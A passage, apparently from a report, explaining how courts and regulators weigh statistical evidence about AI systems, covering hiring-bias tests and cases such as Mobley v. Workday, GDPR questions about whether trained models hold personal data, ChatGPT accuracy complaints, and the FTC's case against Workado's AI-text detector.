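The first step is often harder, because a recruiter may see an algorithm's score along with a CV and a manager's opinion. Title VII lets a plaintiff challenge the whole process as one practice only if its parts can't be separated for analysis.

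The law on age discrimination is easier on employers. They need only prove that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and a plaintiff can't win by pointing to a better alternative.

### The four-fifths rule and the standard-deviation test

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. It divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The agencies generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact, and a larger one may not, for example when it rests on very few applicants. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity, but not age.

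The other test comes from two 1977 Supreme Court decisions. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of a Texas county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned for grand juries over 11 years. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the shortfall was 29 standard deviations. The Court wrote in a footnote that, for large samples, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. It applied the same test to teacher hiring in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. Both cases concerned intentional discrimination, but lower courts have also used the test in disparate impact cases.

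To compare two groups of applicants, an expert calculates

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The result, z, is the gap in standard deviations. Two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of about 0.05, and three to about 0.003.

| Selection rates | Applicants per group | Ratio | Standard deviations | 95% interval for the ratio |
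|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% and 9% | 1,000 | 0.75 | 2.2 | 0.58 to 0.97 |
| 12% and 9% | 100 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.33 to 1.70 |
| 50% and 49% | 100,000 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

Both tests show a disparity in the first row. In the second row, the four-fifths rule shows a disparity, although the data are consistent with a large advantage for either group. In the third row, the gap easily passes the four-fifths rule, but a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 130,000 tries.

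The third pattern is likely for AI tools because they process so many people. With a million applicants per group, selection rates of 12% and 11.9% differ by 2.2 standard deviations.

### Does the gap have to matter in practice?

Some courts require a disparity to be practically significant (large enough to matter) as well as statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance). In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), 78.1% of Black police officers passed a written promotion exam, compared with 89.6% of white officers. The gap was statistically significant, at 2.68 standard deviations, but the Black officers' pass rate was still 87% of the white officers' rate. The federal appeals court in New York held that the disparity wasn't large enough, partly because it would have lost its statistical significance if two more Black officers had passed.

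The appeals court in Boston disagreed in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case about a hair test for cocaine. Over eight years, about 1.3% of Black police officers and cadets tested positive, compared with just under 0.3% of white ones. The court declined to require practical significance, reasoning that nobody had defined it clearly and that the later steps of a case already protect employers from trivial claims. It found that the officers had shown a disparate impact. Two years later, the same court held that the test was related to the job, but that a jury could find the city had refused a less discriminatory alternative.

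*Jones* also shows that a test can satisfy the four-fifths rule even when one group fails it far more often than another. Black officers passed the test about 99% as often as white officers, well above the rule's 80% threshold. But they failed it more than four times as often, and officers who failed could lose their jobs. Because the rule compares pass rates, any test that nearly everyone in each group passes will satisfy it, however much the failure rates differ.

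### Should there be a fixed threshold?

A fixed threshold lets an employer check a hiring tool before using it and helps an agency decide which of thousands of complaints to investigate. A threshold also makes it harder for a striking anecdote to sway a judge, or for an expert to call any gap meaningful.

But neither threshold measures the right thing by itself. The number of standard deviations depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. With 800 applicants per group instead of 1,000, the rates of 12% and 9% give 1.96 standard deviations, just under two, even though the tool hasn't changed. The four-fifths rule ignores sample size, and a vendor can adjust the tool's cutoff until the ratio is 81%, even if a fairer cutoff would work equally well.

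A confidence interval for the ratio is more informative than a pass-or-fail threshold because it shows how big the gap is and how uncertain the estimate is. A threshold is still useful for deciding when an employer has to justify its tool, but passing or failing one shouldn't decide the case. An employer whose tool fails can still defend it with good evidence that the tool predicts job performance. The objection to a low threshold is that employers may hire by race or sex to avoid providing that evidence.

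### Choices that change the answer

A correct calculation can still mislead if the expert chose its inputs to suit a client. In *Hazelwood*, the result depended heavily on the comparison pool. The school district had hired 405 teachers over two years, of whom 15 were Black. Compared with all teachers in the St. Louis area, 15.4% of whom were Black, the shortfall in Black hires was more than six standard deviations. Leaving out the city itself lowered the Black share of the pool to 5.7% and the shortfall to under two standard deviations. The Supreme Court sent the case back partly to settle which pool was right. For an online tool, an expert could use as the pool everyone who applied, everyone who met the minimum qualifications, or only those the tool scored.

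Another choice is which stage of the process to measure. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates passed a written test at 68% of the rate of white candidates, but the state then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the favourable final result was no defence to a claim about the test. An employer therefore can't rely on balanced hiring figures if an algorithm unfairly removed people at an earlier stage.

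The way data are grouped can create a disparity or hide one. Suppose one job accepts half its applicants and another accepts a tenth, each at the same rate for men and women. If 800 men and 200 women apply for the first job, and 200 men and 800 women apply for the second, the overall acceptance rates are 42% for men and 18% for women. The pooled ratio is 0.43, although neither job has a disparity. Splitting the data can hide a disparity. If the 1,000 applicants per group in the table's first row had applied in equal numbers to ten employers, and each employer had selected 12% of one group and 9% of the other, the disparity at each employer would be only 0.7 standard deviations. A defendant could then say that no employer had a statistically significant disparity.

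Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an expert runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no discrimination exists, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), a trial judge excluded a statistician who compared several age groups without correcting for this, and the federal appeals court in Philadelphia overturned the exclusion. The appeals court also let workers over 50 bring their own claim under a statute that protects everyone from the age of 40. Other appeals courts have rejected such subgroup claims.

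A new cutoff or a retrained model can also change the gap, so the expert must test the version and settings that the employer used.

Finally, there are several ways to measure fairness. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and more people in group A are qualified:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
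| Unqualified applicants selected | 100 (20%) | 140 (20%) |
| Overall selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 63% |

The ratio of selection rates is 0.76, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. But it selects qualified applicants at the same rate in both groups, and the same is true of unqualified applicants. The last measure, the share of selected applicants who are qualified, is lower for group B, which suggests the tool is more lenient towards that group. When the share of qualified applicants differs between groups, no imperfect tool can make all these measures equal.

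US law starts with selection rates and considers qualifications mainly when the employer justifies its practice, though a plaintiff's expert often has to account for obvious differences between applicants. The expert may lack the data to do this. Borhani (2025) points out in *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* that hiring databases often omit the experience and skills managers consider. And if the only measure of qualification is past managers' approval, that measure may contain the bias the expert is looking for.

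### Mobley v. Workday

Many of these problems appear in the leading US case on AI hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time.

Mobley's rejections can't establish a disparity, because that requires selection rates for groups. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports the plaintiffs' figures, which they attribute to a Workday witness, of more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday's software in 2024. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, about one person in 2,700 would get no offers from 100 applications. But one person's applications are far from independent,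 and among millions of applicants, many will have a record like Mobley's whether or not the tools discriminate.

So far the rulings have been procedural. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims go ahead. In May 2025 she allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard for allowing this a "low bar". Mobley only had to allege a common policy of using Workday's AI recommendations to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says courts grant such requests almost routinely. More than 15,000 people have joined.

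On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify nationwide classes. Workday opposed this on 10 November and moved to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments, on which no judge has ruled:

- The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.
- The expert declined to give an opinion on causation.
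- For most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that the AI features scored them at all.
- Two different companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether and how to use them.

The first two points are serious if they are right, because nobody can calculate a ratio or a number of standard deviations for the age claim without ages, and the first step of a disparate impact case requires proof that the practice caused the disparity. The last point is an argument against pooling, and its strength depends on whether the features work similarly for different customers.

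Workday also says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and at nearly 500 that hadn't. This proves little statistically, because people who join such a lawsuit will mostly have been unsuccessful everywhere. But with the right data, comparing the two groups of employers could be very useful. If Black applicants' selection ratio were 0.75 where a feature was on and 0.90 where it was off, that would suggest the feature had an effect. Comparing each employer before and after it turned the feature on would be better still, because employers that turn it on may differ from the others in other ways. Testing the 112 employers separately would produce about five gaps larger than two standard deviations by chance alone.

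Limited access to data has restricted what either side can show. In a ruling of 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that she also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to obtain that data on demand. Some of the customers the plaintiffs subpoenaed had told them to ask Workday.

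She did order Workday to produce the demographic reports it files as an employer, because Workday uses its own tools. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), the court noted that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value". But figures for one company's workforce can't show how the tools affected applicants to thousands of other companies. The hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027.

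### Louis v. SafeRent

A similar case about housing ended before the plaintiffs had to prove a disparity. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher that would have covered most of the rent. The landlord turned her down after SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a low score. She and another applicant sued in 2022, arguing that the score relied heavily on credit history and ignored vouchers, and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

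In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley allowed the claim under the federal housing discrimination law to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The plaintiffs cited general racial differences in credit scores and voucher use, which made a disparity in SafeRent's scores plausible but did not measure it. Credit history was only one input to SafeRent's secret scoring formula, so proving a disparity at trial would have required the scores themselves, broken down by race. An expert could also have recalculated the scores with vouchers included, to test whether leaving them out caused the gap and whether including them was a less discriminatory alternative.

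SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the deal in November 2024. The company agreed to restrict its scoring of voucher holders for five years and to have an outside organisation validate any new score for them.

### Bridges and the duty to test

A British court has ruled against a public body for failing to look for a disparity. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In *R (Bridges) v. South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached British public authorities' duty to consider how their actions may affect different groups, because it had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased.

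The police had offered figures on 290 alerts. Of the 188 alerts for men, 124 (66%) were false, compared with 84 of the 102 (82%) for women. The difference is about three standard deviations, but the alerts weren't independent, because many of the false ones for women involved just two faces on the watchlist.

The figures also had the wrong denominator. To find out whether the software wrongly flagged women more often than men, the police needed to divide the false alerts for women by the number of women who walked past the camera, and do the same for men. They couldn't, because the system deleted the images of people who didn't match. If equal numbers of men and women had walked past, innocent men would have had the higher rate of false alerts. The maker wouldn't reveal what data it had trained the software on, and the court held that this commercial secrecy didn't excuse the police from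 their duty.

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, a government-owned measurement institute, reported on newer software that the police were using. It found no statistically significant difference between racial groups in false matches at the recommended setting, but at lower settings the software produced more false matches for Black people than for other groups. A result at one setting therefore can't establish that the software is fair at another.

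### The Dutch ruling on Meta

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body that hears discrimination complaints, went further and ruled from a statistical pattern that Meta had discriminated by sex. The campaign group Global Witness had placed job ads on Facebook without choosing an audience by sex, and Meta's algorithm selected who saw them. More than nine in ten of the users who saw an ad for a receptionist were women, and more than nine in ten of those who saw one for a mechanic were men.

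The Institute didn't need a statistical threshold for a gap that large. If only 100 people had seen the receptionist ad and 90 of them were women, the result would have been eight standard deviations from an even split. An even split isn't necessarily the right comparison, because other advertisers may have paid more to reach men, or women may have clicked on the ad more often. But under EU equality law, once a complainant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to disprove it. Meta had the data on how its system delivered the ads, and it didn't persuade the Institute that the gap had a lawful explanation.

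The ruling isn't binding, so its effect on Meta depends on whether the company, a regulator or a court acts on it. But it shows how much the burden of proof matters. In *Mobley* the plaintiffs must prove causation with data that they have struggled to get, while in the Dutch case much of the uncertainty counted against Meta.

### The federal retreat in the US

The US government has stopped supporting most disparate impact claims. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, had supported Mobley when Workday tried to have his case dismissed, citing its own guidance on AI and adverse impact, which it later deleted. In September 2025 the EEOC told staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact.

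In an opinion issued on 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability based on effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). In the Office's view, disparate impact law covers only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination."

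That reading would change all three steps of a case. The plaintiff would have to show that the practice itself, and not other practices or outside factors, caused the disparity. The employer would need to show only that the practice was rationally connected to a valid business purpose. Any alternative would have to serve that purpose equally well. A hiring algorithm would probably be upheld unless it was close to arbitrary.

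The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts. It also fits poorly with the text of Title VII, which requires the employer to prove "business necessity". The worry about racial quotas is a reasonable objection to treating 80% as a target, but it is weaker when an employer can fix a tool by removing an input that doesn't predict performance, without looking at any applicant's race.

Other agencies have followed the same policy. The Education Department dropped its disparate impact rule in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has also given up disparate impact cases, according to Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026). The FTC argued that these cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC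 Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

The four-fifths rule may lose its official status. According to the law firm Ogletree, the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. The agency appears not to have issued a final rule by early December. Courts could still use the four-fifths rule as a rough guide, and the change would not affect the standard-deviation test because that test comes from the Supreme Court.

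The loss of data may matter more. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large employers to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, a requirement since 1966, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). During the debate, Commissioner Kotagal argued that investigators and employers needed the data for disparate impact analyses, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The reports were never enough to test an algorithm because they describe workforces, not applicants, but they are among the few records that the court ordered Workday to produce.

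The law firm Littler notes that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims under both federal and state law, and only Congress or the courts can change that for Title VII. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that existing law applies the right test to any screening tool, which is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it was developing its approach to AI, considers civil rights law one of the few tools available until Congress acts. The main effect of the federal retreat is that private plaintiffs and the states must pay for experts and fight to obtain data.

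### State rules and evidence of testing

Several states have moved in the opposite direction. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have made evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to discrimination claims about automated hiring systems and to employers' defences. A court can consider the quality, scope and recency of the testing, what it found, and how the employer responded. The regulations don't set a passing score or make testing a complete defence, so an employer that found a large gap and did nothing may be worse off than one whose test found none.

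The rules could matter in *Mobley*, where Judge Lin let the plaintiffs' California claims proceed in June 2026 because they allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). But the ruling on privilege means that the plaintiffs can't see the results of Workday's tests. Workday had published a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias, but Judge Beeler held that merely mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit didn't waive privilege. Workday would find it much harder to keep the results secret if it relied on them in its defence. A company can therefore test under its lawyers' supervision and disclose the results only if they help, so the absence of published results is hard to interpret.

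Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whatever their intent. Connecticut barred employers in October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools. From July 2027, Colorado will require employers to report demographic data even though the federal requirement is ending. Employers will use the format that the federal government used in March 2026, which should keep the figures comparable with earlier years.

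## What evidence do privacy and consumer regulators accept about a model?

Regulators mostly want to see how a company tested its model, and a company that ran no relevant test can lose for that reason alone. In the lawsuits described so far, missing evidence usually hurts the plaintiff. But European privacy law requires companies to show that they comply, and US consumer law requires them to have evidence for a performance claim before advertising it. Neither sets a numerical standard. Regulators have accepted companies' own tests, but have given little weight to tests that measured something other than the point in dispute.

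### The burden of proof in European privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about any identified or identifiable person. Under its accountability principle, the organisation that decides why and how to use such data must comply with the law and be able to show that it does.

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. If a chatbot's weights contain no personal data, its maker doesn't have to find and erase anyone's address from them. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The answer, in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), was no. Regulators must decide case by case, and a model counts as anonymous only if two things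 are true:

- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is "insignificant".
- The likelihood that queries would produce such data, whether or not the user wanted it, is also insignificant.

Both conditions apply to every person whose data the company used. The regulator has to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost, the time they need, the available technology and who has access to the model. Some models can't qualify, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice.

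The company has to supply the evidence. If a regulator can't confirm from the company's documents that the company took effective measures, it may conclude that the company breached the accountability principle. So a company with no test results could be found in breach even if nobody has ever extracted anything from its model.

A company that trained a model unlawfully can benefit greatly from a successful claim that it then made the model anonymous. In the EDPB's view, the unlawful training shouldn't affect later use of the anonymous model, provided that this use involves no personal data.

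### Which tests and documents count

The EDPB suggests that regulators look for structured testing against several kinds of attack:

- membership inference;
- attribute inference, which deduces something unknown about a person, such as an illness;
- regurgitation of training data, and exfiltration, which means getting data out of the model;
- model inversion and reconstruction, which work backwards from the model to its training data, for example to recover a face.

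The EDPB recommends checking documents such as risk assessments and records of the training data's sources and the measures the company took for each source. Test reports should explain who tested the model, when, how and how extensively, and give the results. The EDPB also mentions the ratio of training data to parameters, because a model with many parameters and little data has more capacity to memorise that data. None of these items is decisive, and passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the company tried.

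Differential privacy, which the EDPB gives as an example of a protective technique, can limit the success of every possible membership test, including tests nobody has invented yet. The developer adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. Adding or removing one record then changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance, and the developer chooses ε. As a result, the share of training records that a test correctly identifies can't exceed e^ε times its false positive rate, plus the allowance.

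With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, no test can identify more than about 2.7% of the records. With ε = 8, the formula gives almost 3,000%, so it sets no limit. A developer who reports using differential privacy without giving ε has therefore shown very little. The guarantee usually covers one record. If a person's details appear in ten records, the factor rises from e^ε to e^(10ε).

### Why there is no number

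The term "insignificant" comes from a 2016 ruling by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, about whether a website's operator could identify visitors from their internet addresses. The court reasoned that the risk of identification is insignificant if identifying someone would be illegal or would take disproportionate time, money and labour. The effort required depends on the setting, and the EDPB accepts that a model available only to a company's employees may need different testing from one open to the public.

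A low percentage can also be misleading. Suppose a chatbot has a 0.1% chance of revealing a woman's home address each time someone asks a certain question. Asking about 3,000 times would give a 95% chance of getting the address at least once, and would cost $3 at a tenth of a cent per attempt. Recognising the right address among the 3,000 answers is harder. It is easy if the chatbot gives that address far more often than any other, but otherwise it may be impossible.

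Without a numerical threshold, two regulators could read the same test report and disagree, and a company can't know beforehand what result would be good enough.

### Reading a test result under the opinion

A successful extraction is strong evidence that a model isn't anonymous, provided the output wasn't a guess. If an employer always uses the format firstname.surname, a model can produce someone's correct work email address even if the address wasn't in its training data. The tester can check for this by asking for the same details about similar people who weren't in the training data. But showing that the output was a guess may not clear the company, because the EDPB also counts inaccurate personal data that someone infers from the model.

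A failed extraction attempt is harder to interpret. Suppose a company picks 10,000 people at random from its training data, tries to extract their phone numbers, and gets none. By the rule of three, those prompts could probably extract the numbers of fewer than 0.03% of the people in the data. If the data covers 100 million people, that could still be almost 30,000 people, and the EDPB's conditions protect each of them.

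A random sample is also likely to miss the people most at risk. Memorisation increases with model size, prompt length and how often a text appears in the training data, according to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), which argues that memorisation makes language models personal data. A better test would use long prompts and deliberately include many people whose details appear repeatedly in that data.

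Membership inference is weaker evidence, whether the result is positive or negative. The test by Banaei and colleagues caught 3.8% of training documents at a 1% false positive rate, so a negative result multiplies the odds that a document was in the training data by 0.962/0.99, or about 0.97. A regulator who thought there was a 50% chance that the document was in the training data would lower that to 49%. A company therefore can't show that its model is anonymous by reporting that this test found nothing.

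A positive result from a membership test might justify further investigation, but a regulator can demand the training data and search it directly. The importance of the result also depends on what membership reveals about a person. If a model was trained only on records of an HIV clinic's patients, membership reveals a diagnosis, whereas knowing that a company's crawler collected someone's public web page reveals almost nothing.

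In a footnote on what people can infer from models, the EDPB cites the paper by Zhang and colleagues on the limits of membership inference. The paper's position is compatible with the EDPB's. Zhang and colleagues ask whether an accuser can prove that data was used, while the GDPR requires the company to show that the risk is insignificant. An unreliable test is of little help to either the accuser or the company.

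### Hamburg's view and the court's 2025 ruling

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's privacy regulator argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. The paper accepts that a chatbot may output personal data, but treats the chatbot as separate from the model inside it. Its first thesis, according to poklaszlo's *Do large language models store personal data?* (2024), is that merely storing a language model isn't processing under the GDPR. The regulator reasoned that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals", as quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024).

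Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* contrasts Hamburg's position with the view that any company deploying a model must first check whether personal data could be extracted from it and, if so, whether the developer trained it lawfully. This check would be unnecessary under Hamburg's position, and the law firm thinks it would take considerable effort.

The EDPB considers that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a form that hides the connection, and the extraction research supports this. A model that can reproduce most of a novel from its opening words has kept specific sequences of text, and such a sequence could also be a name and an address. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), also holds that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim. Hamburg was right that weights aren't a database with a row for each person, but its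 view is no longer a safe basis for assuming that a model is anonymous, because regulators must take the "utmost account" of the EDPB's opinion.

In September 2025 the Court of Justice gave some support to a narrower version of the argument. In *EDPS v. SRB*, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had sent the consultancy Deloitte comments from people affected by a Spanish bank's collapse, with codes in place of their names. The agency could match the codes to names, but Deloitte said it couldn't. The court held that coded data can be personal data for one holder but not another, depending on whether the holder has means reasonably likely to identify the people. The agency's duty to inform people of the recipients of their data depended on whether the agency itself could identify them.

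The case wasn't about AI, but its reasoning could extend to models. The same weights might be personal data for a developer that also holds the training data, but not for a company that uses the model only to sort invoices. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* reaches a similar conclusion. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on which prompts are reasonably likely in each application. This reasoning doesn't help a developer that lets anyone download its model, because the court also recognised that data can become personal when its holder passes it to someone who can identify the people in it.

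In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. The proposal appears not to have become law by early December 2026.

### Complaints about false statements

People have complained more often about false statements than about memorised ones. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about the person. The Austrian regulator passed the complaint to its Irish counterpart.

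In March 2025 noyb filed another complaint, this time in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision on its merits.

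Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, imposed the best-known European penalty against OpenAI, a €15 million fine that didn't last. In a decision dated November 2024, it found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and hadn't properly informed people, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also objected to the lack of age checks and to OpenAI's failure to report a data breach. The Garante didn't need to measure how often ChatGPT was wrong to make any of these findings.

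A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that the court considered only jurisdiction, the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. Under the GDPR, one national regulator takes the lead for a company with an establishment in the European Economic Area. Ireland's regulator became the lead for OpenAI in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision, so the Garante should have handed over the case. The court didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the law or say what evidence would have been enough.

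The annulled decision was the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Garante's €5 million fine in 2025 against Luka, maker of the companion chatbot Replika, also concerned legal basis, transparency and age checks.

### One false output or a rate?

One false output can be enough for an individual complaint, because the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. This right doesn't depend on how often the company makes similar mistakes about others, so Holmen doesn't have to show what share of users ChatGPT invents crimes about.

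Numbers become useful when the company claims to have fixed the problem. If OpenAI put Holmen's question to the same version of the model 300 times and the accusation never appeared, the rule of three would put its rate for that question below 1%. The trials would be close to independent because the complaint concerns one person and one question, unlike a test with prompts about hundreds of different news articles. But a different wording might still produce the accusation. A web search can also hide an error that remains in the model. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT was searching the web for Holmen and no longer called him a murderer, but noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model.

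A complaint about the whole system needs different evidence. The most detailed example is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), conducted with the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. Canadian law allows some inaccuracy in a chatbot's statements about people. The federal law requires personal information to be as accurate as its purpose demands, and a wedding speech demands less accuracy than the assessment of a job application. The investigators reasoned that users need to know roughly how accurate a chatbot's answers are to judge whether an answer is good enough for their purpose.

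OpenAI couldn't tell them. It confirmed that it had never assessed how accurate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were when asked about individuals. The report contains several other figures:

| What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers in nine subjects, such as history and code | 70–80% accurate, with GPT-3.5 on average 19 points lower |
| How often ChatGPT added false information when summarising a document | 3% |
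| Various OpenAI models' answers about people, without web search | 15.5% to 70% accurate, with an average of 41% |
| GPT-5-Thinking's biographies of people | 1.0% errors with web search, 3.7% without |

When the investigators asked about personal information, OpenAI offered the 3% figure, from an outside study. The investigators gave it little weight because summarising a document is a different task from answering a question about a person. OpenAI objected that its nine subject tests weren't meant to measure the accuracy of personal information either. The objection was fair but didn't help OpenAI, which had no evidence that its answers about people were any better.

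The federal and Alberta regulators found that OpenAI had breached the accuracy rules, partly for this reason and partly because its warnings to users were inadequate. British Columbia's regulator found a breach where someone used outputs about a person to make a decision about that person, or where OpenAI disclosed the outputs to another organisation. Quebec's regulator made no finding on accuracy because its rule covers only information used to make a decision about someone, and the evidence didn't show that ChatGPT had used information in this way.

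The investigators relied on OpenAI's submissions, interviews with its staff and their own use of ChatGPT, and treated news stories and published studies only as illustrations. They didn't estimate an error rate themselves. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly named an academic as a participant in a research project and repeated the claim when asked to confirm it. This example shows that a user can't check an answer by asking the chatbot again, but not how common such errors are.

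They also found that OpenAI had failed in its duty of accountability by releasing ChatGPT without establishing how accurate its statements about people were. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) quotes an OpenAI co-founder who recalled that factual errors were the team's biggest concern before launch. The team went ahead because the model seemed a bit more factual than others "according to our limited evaluations".

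The federal regulator considers the accuracy complaint conditionally resolved, citing OpenAI's new web search feature, its published test results and its promise to explain the limits of ChatGPT's accuracy. It accepted that the GPT-5 results appear to show fewer errors. These results deserve some caution because they come from OpenAI, and because a model may make fewer errors about people with enough written about them to fill a biography than about someone like Holmen. Tests of this kind usually count errors per factual claim, not per answer. If a biography contains 40 claims and errors are independent, about 78% of biographies would contain at least one mistake at an error rate of 3.7% per claim, and about a third would at 1%.

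### Advertising claims in the US: Workado

The FTC can act against deceptive advertising without showing that anyone's privacy or equality rights are at stake. Under its long-standing approach, a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about a product before it makes the claim, and an unsupported claim is deceptive even if it later proves true. If the company fights the case in court, the FTC has the burden of proof, but it can win by showing that the company's evidence was inadequate, without establishing how well the product works.

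Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that Workado hadn't built the underlying model or tested it on the sort of text its customers submitted, which was mostly marketing copy and other everyday writing. Students in Norway had created the model for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from their own tests on academic text. Workado told customers that the tool also worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4.

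The students had also published results for other kinds of text. On a mixture of human and AI-generated non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, which is the figure comparable to 98.3%. It correctly identified only 53.2% of the AI-generated texts in that category. The FTC confused the two measures when it announced the case, calling 53% the tool's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content.

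The complaint calls the tool barely better than a coin toss for users who want to know whether AI-generated copy would be detected. That is fair for this purpose, but a coin would also flag half of all human writing. If the tool's 74.5% overall accuracy and 53.2% detection rate for AI text come from the same test, and half of the texts were human, it correctly cleared about 95.8% of the human texts. Its false positive rate would then be about 4.2% and its likelihood ratio about 13, compared with 1 for a coin. It would still wrongly flag about four of every hundred essays that students wrote themselves, which is a serious error for those students.

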